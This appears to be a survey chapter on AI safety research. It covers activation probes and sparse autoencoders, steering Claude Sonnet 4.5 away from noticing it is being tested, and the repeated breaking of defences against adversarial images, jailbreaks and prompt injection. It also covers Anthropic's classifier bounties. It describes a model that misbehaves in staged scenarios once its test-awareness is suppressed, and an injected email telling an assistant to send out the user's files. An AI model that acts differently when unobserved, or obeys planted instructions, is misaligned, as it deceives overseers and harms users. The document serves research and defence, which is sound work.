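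Probes are attractive because they cost little to run. A probe reads activations that the model being monitored has already computed, whereas checking every prompt with a second language model could double the expense. The best probes classified requests about as well as prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers also tested a system in which a probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. When the probe passed on about 8% of prompts, the pair made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

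Long prompts caused the most trouble for plain linear probes, which average their scores over all tokens. If ten tokens in a prompt of 100 each score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5. With the same ten tokens in a prompt of 10,000, the average is 0.005, which is too low to notice. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that use the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text. They still trained these on short prompts, because training on long ones cost more than ten times as much.

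So the linear probe's near-perfect score in March 2025 had made probes look better than they were. The probes Kramár and colleagues favour are no longer linear, and they still have trouble with jailbreaks and long conversations and do little against attackers who adapt to them. The comparison also includes no SAE probe, so it remains unclear whether SAEs would have handled long prompts better. Even so, the team that gave up on improving SAEs helped to put a working safeguard into a major product within a year, which is a strong argument for the decision. Two studies by Cunningham and colleagues also found that probes need little compute and are promising for catching misuse.

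### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

According to Google DeepMind, SAEs did not beat the steering vector that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, supports a weaker claim.

Anthropic tested fourteen directions. Ten were SAE latents, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario. The researchers subtracted each direction in turn while the model worked through 100 staged situations designed to elicit misbehaviour. Without intervention, the model's output mentioned being in a test more than 80% of the time, and the model never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the directions reduced these mentions, and subtracting some of them raised the rate of misbehaviour, to 8 or 9% at most. As a control, the researchers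 subtracted ten random latents at the same strength, which produced no misbehaviour, so the increase was not simply a result of damaging the model.

Anthropic says that some directions worked better than others in this experiment, but it does not rank the latents against the prompt pairs. A fair ranking was hardly possible, since Anthropic tuned the strengths by hand and scaled the two kinds of direction differently. With 100 situations, a gap of one percentage point is also just one response. In a second experiment, with longer conversations, two directions stood out for increasing several kinds of worrying behaviour. One was a latent for fake or suspicious content, and the other came from the pair of prompts about fiction. The evidence looks like a tie, which still favours the prompt pairs because they take far less work.

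### Finding things nobody had labelled

Before the steering experiments in that audit, Anthropic also used the SAE for something a steering vector could not have done. It compared the latents of an early version of the model with those of the finished one, without specifying what to look for. On the staged scenarios, latents for fake content, fictional content and machine-generated text were among the ten that had grown most during training. On ordinary documents, almost nothing had changed. The finding was not a complete surprise, since the model had also begun to say more often that it was being tested, but it suggested that this awareness was growing inside the model and not just in what it said.

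This use of SAEs, called unsupervised discovery, is the one Google DeepMind still recommends. For example, SAEs have found latents that seem to be active only when a model can recall facts about the person or thing under discussion. By adjusting these latents, researchers could make the model invent facts when it would otherwise have declined to answer, or decline to answer easy questions.

In another example, an auditing exercise, Sam Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to find it. SAEs helped them find it, but they also had access to data that included the suspicious training documents. In comments on the March 2025 post, Marks acknowledged that an ordinary search of that data by meaning also worked well. He took this as a sign that it is easier than he had realised to understand training data without interpretability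 tools.

Marks nevertheless thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson from its probing experiment. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not make sparse probes generalise better. In his view, the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, the result is weak evidence about SAEs in particular. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but that the size of the gap implied the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. They added that the team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved.

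Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from cases where no labelled data can isolate the part of a model's thinking that matters. For example, a model may tell people what it believes or what they believe, and these usually match. A probe needs examples where they differ. In earlier work, he and other researchers used SAEs on a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had learned to use gender as a clue. They removed the latents related to gender without using data that separated gender from profession.

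Later someone found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks concedes that the task was easier than he had thought, which makes him less confident in the method, but he still thinks the argument is sound. Another commenter doubted that the situation would arise often in practice, since a developer willing to put effort into interpretability could put it into collecting better data instead.

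### Is the dictionary at fault?

Work on SAEs continued. Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its first public set of SAEs, in the same month as its strategy statement, and several groups spent 2026 looking for the causes of the poor results. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should not abandon sparse coding, the older idea behind SAEs. Like an SAE, sparse coding describes each activation as a sum of a few dictionary items, but it searches for the best combination separately for every activation, while an SAE's encoder computes a combination in one step.

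Their case begins with superposition. A concept can have its own direction in the activations and still be hard for a linear probe to read, because many other directions overlap with it. Suppose a model has n concepts, of which at most k are active at once. Leaving out constant factors, the activations need about this many dimensions for someone to recover the concepts:

Sparse search: k × ln(n / k)

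Linear readout: (k² / ln k) × ln(n / k)

For a million concepts with 100 active at once, the search needs 100 × 9.21, or about 920 dimensions. The linear readout needs (10,000 / 4.61) × 9.21, or about 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the search but far too few for the linear readout.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data, withholding some combinations of concepts from training and then evaluating each method on them. When they gave the slow search the true dictionary, it classified the withheld combinations with about 97% accuracy, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. The SAE failed mainly because the directions in its dictionary were substantially wrong. Replacing its one-step encoder with the slow search, while keeping its dictionary, made no meaningful difference, although they had suspected the encoder because it can learn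 which concepts usually appear together.

The work is a good reason to study dictionaries, but not yet a reason to replace probes with SAEs. With up to 500 concepts, an older method of learning dictionaries beat linear probes on the withheld combinations, by about 92% to 83%. With thousands of concepts it did worse than the probes, and a language model presumably has far more. On eight text-classification tasks with real activations from Gemma-2-2B, the older method averaged 95.8%, linear probes 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%. None of those tasks withheld combinations of concepts, since no public benchmark for natural language does.

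### Do tasks crowd out understanding?

A researcher commenting on the December statement objected to the whole programme, arguing that scientific breakthroughs often come from open-ended curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to foresee. The commenter said that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that they would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might produce results within ten years. The commenter also feared that research aimed at modest practical gains could end up mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Others replied that most progress comes in small steps, and that such steps can substantially reduce the risks from AI.

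The Google DeepMind team accepts part of the objection, granting that undirected research may produce the most important insights. It says its members disagree about how much of this research there should be. Its argument is about what one more researcher should work on. Most interpretability researchers enjoy curiosity-driven work, so the team expects that the field already does too much of it. This is plausible but hard to check, and the team admits that it can't easily tell how crowded the ambitious projects are.

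Google DeepMind's best example also came from curiosity. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment began when Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey uses tasks to confirm a finding at the end, and has found them less helpful along the way. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it behave any worse, so a group that aimed only to reduce those mentions could have stopped too early. Google DeepMind answers that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover by chance. It would keep the time limit for most researchers.

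### How much one task can show

Google DeepMind's results are enough to show that linear probes were the better tool for its task, which was detecting harmful requests with thousands of labelled examples. The probes performed better than SAEs and used less compute. The case for moving away from SAEs is weaker in settings less like this one, and even among classifiers there are exceptions. Google DeepMind cites work by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only text.

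An SAE might also have lost points for finding a concept of harm that the model really uses but that differs slightly from the labellers'. One commenter on the March 2025 post proposed avoiding this problem by testing predictions of what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a prompt. If latents did better than probes on that test, the original experiment would look like a poor guide to how well SAEs describe a model.

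The team was deciding how to spend its time, which takes less evidence than judging the method. In 2025 there was little reason to keep working on reconstruction scores, and the results of 2026 have weakened the case further. There is less evidence on whether SAEs help with discovery. They have succeeded in only a handful of cases, and in two of those a much simpler method did well once someone tried it. In a fairer trial, researchers would hide goals in several models, keep documents that reveal the goals away from the investigators, and have some teams use SAEs while others use only prompts and probes.

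## Why do defences against adversarial inputs keep failing?

Google's probes for Gemini do little against attackers who adapt to them, and most defences against adversarial inputs have the same weakness. In 2013, two research groups, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, reported that deliberately altering images could make neural networks misread them, even when the images looked unchanged to people. Researchers have proposed defences ever since, and other researchers have broken nearly all of them. This negative result is older than those on unlearning and sparse autoencoders, and many more cases support it.

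### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs as a linear probe does, shows the problem in its simplest form. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 values in all, each between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each value by 0.01 where the weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 where the weight is negative, so that every change moves the score the same way:

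150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15

If the score rises from −5 to 10, the probability the classifier gives the attacker's preferred label rises from about 0.7% to above 99.99%. No input value has moved by more than 1% of its range, a change a person would hardly notice.

Random changes of the same size typically shift the score by only about 0.0001 × √150,528, or 0.04, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. A classifier can therefore be almost unaffected by noise and still fail against a deliberately chosen change, so its accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to its accuracy under attack.

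Neural networks are not linear, but most behave roughly linearly over very small changes to their input. The gradient then has the same role as the weights in a linear model. For each input value, it gives how much the model's error would change if that value rose slightly. Anyone who has the model can calculate it.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where x is an image, y is its correct label and ℓ is the loss:

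minimise over θ: average of ℓ(x, y; θ)

Adversarial training replaces each image with the most damaging version an attacker could make of it:

minimise over θ: average of [maximum over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ)]

Here δ is the attacker's change to the image, and no entry of δ may exceed ε in size. The inner maximum finds the worst change for the current model, and the outer minimum trains the model to classify the changed image correctly.

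For the linear classifier, the inner maximum can be calculated exactly, because the worst change moves the score by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. Adversarial training thus penalises every weight, and the classifier learns to rely on a few strong clues instead of thousands of faint ones. Neural networks have no such formula, so the training program searches for a bad change in several steps, each of which takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. With seven search steps, training takes about eight times as much computation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the relative increase is greater still if the model must also be much larger.

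Adversarial training takes extra computation, but it gives real protection. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked a network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The attacker could change each colour value in an image by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels. The network still classified 47% of the images correctly, whereas an undefended network gets almost none right under such an attack.

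The protection required more computing power and also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, from about 95% for an ordinary network to about 87% for Madry's. Athalye and colleagues add that others had found the method hard to apply to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and that training against one kind of small change gives only limited protection against other kinds.

### Defences that passed their own tests

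Most researchers tried methods that needed less compute, and many reported far better results than 47%. A defence holds if it keeps roughly the robustness its developers claimed under an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed with that defence in mind.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods, from seven papers, that try to detect and reject altered images rather than classify them correctly. All ten could be defeated. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits. Six were much less effective than their developers believed even when the attacker did not know about the detector.

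Two of the detectors were trained on examples of altered digits. They caught about 98% of altered digits when the attacker didn't know about them. When the attacker took the detectors into account, every attack succeeded, with alterations only about 10% larger on average. On CIFAR-10, these detectors could catch 70% of altered images only by also flagging 40% of the harmless ones.

Combining detectors did not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports adaptive attacks on several combinations, none of which was more than slightly stronger than its components.

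Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. Seven appeared strong because of what the researchers called obfuscated gradients. Standard tests follow the gradient to find a damaging change to the input, and these defences made the gradient useless. Some included a step with no gradient, some added randomness, and some made the calculation so long that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit.

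Hiding a model's gradients stops one method of search from finding the damaging inputs, but the inputs still exist. Athalye and colleagues searched with methods that did not depend on the missing gradients. They completely broke six of the seven defences that hid gradients and partly broke the seventh. The other two of the nine defences, adversarial training and a variant of it, performed as their developers claimed. Only adversarial training gave much protection, since the variant kept just 15% accuracy against changes half as large as those used to test adversarial training.

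Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test is too weak. If an attacker may change an image without limit, every attack should succeed, because the attacker could replace the whole image. If the defence still seems to work, the test is probably too weak. Another sign is that random guessing finds a damaging change that a systematic search missed.

### Adaptive tests that were not adaptive enough

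In response to this criticism, researchers began testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences, nearly all of which had passed adaptive tests. None withstood the new attacks, and most were no more robust than a baseline model.

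Breaking these defences required no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues found that developers often reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Others built attacks so complicated that they failed for reasons unrelated to the defence. One team required its attack to satisfy four conditions at once and also left a standard step out of its code. A simpler attack reduced the defended model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without ever triggering the detector.

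Some of the thirteen defences combined a new idea with adversarial training, and many of these were less robust than adversarial training alone. Training a model against weak attacks makes it resistant to weak attacks, but not necessarily to stronger ones.

These findings are unusually reliable because Tramèr and colleagues sent them to the developers before publishing, and the developers of twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed that they were accurate. The thirteenth group did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that some version of these techniques might improve robustness, but that nobody had yet shown it with a strong enough test.

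### Redwood's filter for violent stories

Alignment researchers are interested in adversarial training because a model might behave well in every ordinary situation but disastrously in a very rare one, even without hostile users. If researchers could find the rare situations during training, they could train the failure away. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*.

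The team used missed injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophes. One language model added a sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a second model, the classifier, had to block every continuation in which a character was injured. After training the classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, the team ran three rounds of adversarial training. Contractors first wrote examples of injuries that the classifier missed, then GPT-3 paraphrased them, and finally contractors wrote more with the help of an editing tool.

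The training doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure with the tool, from 13 minutes to 26. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. Increasing the 26 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about twelve more doublings, and nothing in the experiment suggests that further rounds of training would keep doubling the time.

Adversarial training did not improve the classifier on ordinary text. Of 2,447 injurious continuations that nobody had written to deceive it, it missed two before the training and two after. It was already very cautious, blocking any continuation to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury. This threshold also blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations, but raters found the remaining stories almost as good as unfiltered ones.

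The project tested one defence, which was less reliable than Redwood wanted, though Ziegler and colleagues claimed only a partial gain in the paper. Redwood later said that its first announcement had been too positive and that the project had fallen well short of its aim. But it did not consider the outcome a clean negative result, because its own training choices might explain the failure. For instance, many of the contractors' examples were borderline, so the classifier saw few blatant ones. Ziegler and colleagues could construct more blatant failures themselves. They also suspected that a larger model would have made fewer mistakes simply by understanding the stories better.

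### Superhuman Go programs

Go is a good test of whether more capable models are safer, because the best programs play far better than any human. The game is adversarial and limits opponents to legal moves, so practice should prepare a program for hostile play.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They won more than 97% of their games against it, even when it searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level. The opponents lost to amateurs, but they beat KataGo because it badly misjudges certain groups of stones that form a ring, a mistake that people can easily learn to avoid.

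Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against this weakness, and none held against newly trained opponents:

- **Practice positions.** KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training games. The improved program never lost to the original opponent. After further training, however, that opponent won 92% of games with a slightly different version of the same strategy. The extra training took only 8% of the computing power the defence had used.
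- **Repeated rounds.** Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an opponent and training the program to beat it, nine times over. The final program lost only a few per cent of its games to the opponents it had trained against. A further opponent, with 26% of the program's total computing power, beat it in up to 90% of games.
- **A different design.** They replaced the type of neural network that most Go programs use with another type, a vision transformer, and trained it to roughly the level of the best human players. It lost 78% of games to an opponent that exploited the same weakness.

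The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the strongest new opponent won only 42% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions before each move. Another opponent won 81% of games against a program that examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the program examined 4,096. Deeper search takes longer, so this protection slows the defender's play in every game.

Changing the network ruled out one explanation for the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is that these programs learn by playing against copies of themselves. A copy has the same blind spot, so it never exploits it.

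### Twelve defences for language models

Language models brought two new versions of the problem, jailbreaks, which come from the user, and prompt injections, which are instructions a third party plants in something the model will read. For example, an assistant might open an email containing instructions to send its user's private files elsewhere. Developers responded with new defences and mostly tested them on fixed lists of known attacks.

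Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve of these defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper is part of the 2026 USENIX Security conference. They used automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and adapted their effort to each defence. Most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero for attackers:

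| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt that a program has optimised | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | every case tested |
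| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate detectors that flag suspicious text | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector that flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

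All twelve defences failed, though some had done well in fixed tests. Standard attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate. Circuit breaking, which fine-tuning had already defeated in the work on models with public weights, also failed here against users who changed only their prompts.

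Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded on every case. This shows that determined people can get through, but not how often one person would.

The high percentages also need careful interpretation, because the researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, for the detectors, let the attack see the detector's confidence score. They tested whether a defence could fail, not how many resources an attacker would need to make it fail. They also used each defence's own benchmark where they could, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. They acknowledge that detectors can still block careless or unsophisticated attackers and are therefore useful as one safeguard among several.

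Zhan, Fang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about prompt injection. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they tested eight defences and bypassed all of them more than half the time. A defence that fails just over 50% of the time may still have partial value.

### Why the pattern repeats

A developer has to publish or deploy a defence before anyone can attack it, so the attacker always chooses last. The attacker also needs only one method that works, as Athalye and colleagues point out.

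Repeated attempts increase the attacker's advantage. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and a chance above 99% after 500. Real attackers do better because they learn from their failures.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an AI attacker reads each reply and changes its approach. The attacker's first message succeeded only 0 to 1% of the time, so a developer who tested only first messages would conclude that the model was nearly safe.

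Resisting a known attack takes comparatively little computing power. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. A developer can therefore truthfully report that a defence stops every attack on a list, but this is almost no evidence that it will stop other attacks. Tramèr and colleagues state the general rule that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust.

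Developers also have trouble noticing that their tests are weak, because a failed attack looks the same whether the defence is strong or the attack is badly made. Someone who hopes the defence works has little reason to keep trying after the first few failures. The same problem arose in the debate about unlearning, where the string search that had failed against RMU worked once Łucki and colleagues adapted it.

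Automated tests still miss weaknesses that people find. Tramèr and colleagues compared their hand-designed attacks with AutoAttack, a standard set of automated tests for image models. AutoAttack's developers had tested four of the same thirteen defences, and against two of them it succeeded only partly, while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. The gap is larger for language models, where people still outperform automated searches. The models that researchers use to judge whether an attack succeeded can also be fooled, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

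### What the theory suggests

Some of the difficulty may lie in the data. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proved that in certain simple settings a classifier cannot be both highly accurate and robust. Suppose a classifier has one strong clue, either 1 or −1, that points to the right label 85% of the time, and 10,000 faint clues. Each faint clue is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1, but is shifted towards the right label by 0.03 on average.

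Suppose a classifier can use one strong clue, which is either 1 or −1 and matches the label 85% of the time, and 10,000 faint clues, each of which leans towards the right label by 0.03 on average. The faint clues total 300 on average with a spread of 100, so their sum points to the right label about 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every clue by 0.06 towards the wrong label, each faint clue leans the wrong way by 0.03, and the sum is wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue keeps its 85% accuracy, because a shift of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into −1. Relying on the faint clues therefore makes the classifier more accurate on ordinary inputs but vulnerable to the attack.

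Robustness may also need more data. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied another simple setting, in which one training example can be enough for an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. For the 150,528 values above, the square root is about 388.

Both results concern artificial data, and real images may differ. The drop from 95% to 87% with adversarial training is at least consistent with a trade-off. But a trade-off can't be the whole explanation, because defences also failed in Go, where Tseng and colleagues note that there is no fundamental conflict between playing well and playing robustly.

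### No defence has held, but could one?

Defences have failed repeatedly, but this doesn't prove that they must. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, which they had chosen for variety rather than at random. Even in a random sample, all thirteen would fail about 5% of the time if a fifth of all such defences were sound (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The broader record makes it unlikely that the share of sound defences is that high, but no number of broken defences can show that it is zero.

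In Go, a defence that works against every opponent is possible in principle, because a finite game with no hidden information and no chance has a perfect strategy that no opponent can beat. Nobody yet knows whether a program can be trained to come close to it. Amateurs avoid the mistake that defeats KataGo, so at least that weakness isn't inherent in the game. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against many more attacks, or against a varied population of opponents, might work.

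Certified defences offer a way out of the cycle because they come with a mathematical proof. For the linear classifier, a change of at most ε per value can move the score by at most ε × 1,505, where 1,505 is the sum of the sizes of its weights. If the score for an image is 5, no attack, known or unknown, can reverse the decision with changes smaller than 5 / 1,505, or about 0.0033, per value.

For neural networks, researchers must calculate a bound on how far the score could move, and the bounds are often loose. A popular alternative classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how large a change this vote can withstand. On ImageNet, their method guaranteed the correct answer for 49% of images against changes with a total size of 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly over an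 image's 150,528 values, a change of that size is 0.0013 per value, or about a third of one brightness level.

Athalye and colleagues left certified defences out of their study, so the finding that most defences fail does not apply to these. But they guarantee very little, because a certificate covers only the images and the kind of change in its proof, not a rotated photograph or a different camera angle.

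Proving that a model resists every allowed change to its input is harder for language than for images, because someone must first define which changes are allowed. For images, the definition can be a limit on how much the pixel values change. There is no obvious equivalent for a conversation, since a jailbreak can be any text, and Redwood likewise let its contractors write whatever they wanted.

As of 2026, progress in defending image models has been slow and partial. By 2024, the best models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, correctly classified between 70% and 80% of the tiny images in CIFAR-10 under changes of about the size that had reduced the accuracy of Madry's network to 47%, though this result covers only one kind of change. Adversarial training remains the method that works. In their 2026 conference paper, Nasr and colleagues write that, among approaches that train on attacks,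 only those that search for new attacks during training have made image models meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of attack they train on.

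## What do developers do when no single defence can be trusted?

Developers' published plans now assume that some attacks will succeed. Companies protect a model with several imperfect safeguards, pay people to attack them, and try to limit the harm a successful attack can do. When Anthropic announced its main defence against jailbreaks in February 2025, it conceded that researchers had described such attacks more than ten years earlier. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) adds that the company still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in commercial use. Researchers have also changed what they accept as evidence that a defence works.

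### The rule that defences must face adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues called for adaptive tests in 2018. Carlini, Athalye and others published a guide to such testing, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, in 2019, and Tramèr and colleagues repeated the call in 2020. Adaptive tests assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have made the same assumption about their own systems since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote about it in 1883.

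Papers on defending image classifiers had largely adopted the rule by 2020, but research on defending language models began with a lower standard. Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of these defences worse than the testing of image classifier defences a decade earlier. They cite academic papers and documents from Meta's Llama team and xAI as examples of work that relies on fixed lists of old attacks.

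Many researchers test a defence by running a standard attack with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence, partly because attacking a language model can take so much computation. A short program can break an image classifier, but GCG, the automated search for jailbreak strings, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues ask researchers to try breaking their own defences by hand, publish code that others can easily attack, and tell human testers exactly how the defence works. Even then, passing a good test doesn't prove that a defence is secure.

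Papers on language models often ignore this norm, but some newer benchmarks include adaptive attacks. Jain and colleagues let their AI attacker continue for 15 rounds, and its success rate rose from almost zero to between 8.3% and 19.0%, depending on the model under attack. Three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a developer who tests with a single adaptive attacker will still miss many weaknesses.

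### Anthropic's classifiers and the people paid to break them

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes separate models that check a chatbot's conversations. The team started with a constitution, a written list of rules describing permitted and forbidden content. For example, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote sample questions and answers for each category, and the team translated them, paraphrased them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks.

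They trained two classifiers on this material, one that reads the user's prompt and one that reads the answer as the chatbot writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it stops the chatbot if the estimate passes a threshold. To cover a new kind of attack, the company can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

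The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly all harmful questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues reason that a novice trying to make a weapon needs reliable, detailed answers to many questions in a row and cannot check whether an answer is right.

To test a prototype, the developers invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions. They estimate that the 183 people who took an active part spent 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

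The prototype used too much compute and refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues then built a lighter version, which raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, this version cut the attackers' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. However, the reassuring result from thousands of hours of human attack came from the prototype, not from this more practical version. The refusal figure is also uncertain because it amounts to only about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested.

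Anthropic next opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. For five days nobody got it to answer all eight, but by the end four people had, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also did not change the classifiers during the week, although in normal operation it could investigate accounts that keep triggering them and retrain against whatever those users had found. The first argument is convincing, but the strength of the second depends on how fast the company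 would notice and respond, which the demonstration did not test.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, was disappointed that Anthropic counted only universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also show a worrying gap. The bounty results partly support his objection. Participants extracted some harmful information, though none got more than six of the ten questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. A patient attacker could also combine several partial jailbreaks.

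### The 2026 successor

Further testing showed that attackers could get past both classifiers by disguising a conversation so that the prompt and the answer each looked harmless when read alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. The single classifier resisted attacks better but used 50% more compute.

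They reduced the cost by checking in stages. In the final system a linear probe on the chatbot's own activations checks every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then combines their two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Paid testers attacked each version. In the table below, a serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and a universal jailbreak is one that got answers to all eight. An answer counted only if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's.

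| System | Computing cost, 2025 design = 100 | Share of real traffic refused | Serious failures found | Universal jailbreaks found by paid testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 1 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0 |
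| Probe, then probe and classifier together (final system) | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0 |

The evidence for the reduction in extra computing is solid. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1% of what Claude Opus 4 needs to answer users, compared with 23.7% for the first system.

The gain in robustness is less certain, because one failure is too few to rank the systems. If the final system had failed as often per attempt as the 2025 design, testers would have found 3.7 failures on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the failure rate of the version with two classifiers in sequence, they would have found one or none about 48% of the time. The versions also guarded different chatbots, and the terms of the bounty changed.

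The zeros in the last column also don't rule out universal jailbreaks. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found their one serious failure after 30 hours.

Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Much of that improvement did not come from the new design, because the team's own rebuilt version of the 2025 design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. An average over all traffic can also hide which requests are refused most often. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If such requests made up 1% of traffic and received all the refusals, the system would refuse one in 20 of them.

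### Prompt injection and what officials say about it

Classifiers like these recognise forbidden content, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, but a prompt injection often contains none. A request to forward a file is ordinary when it comes from the user, but an attack when it comes from a stranger's email. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked innocuous, so a detector could catch them only by also flagging a lot of harmless text.

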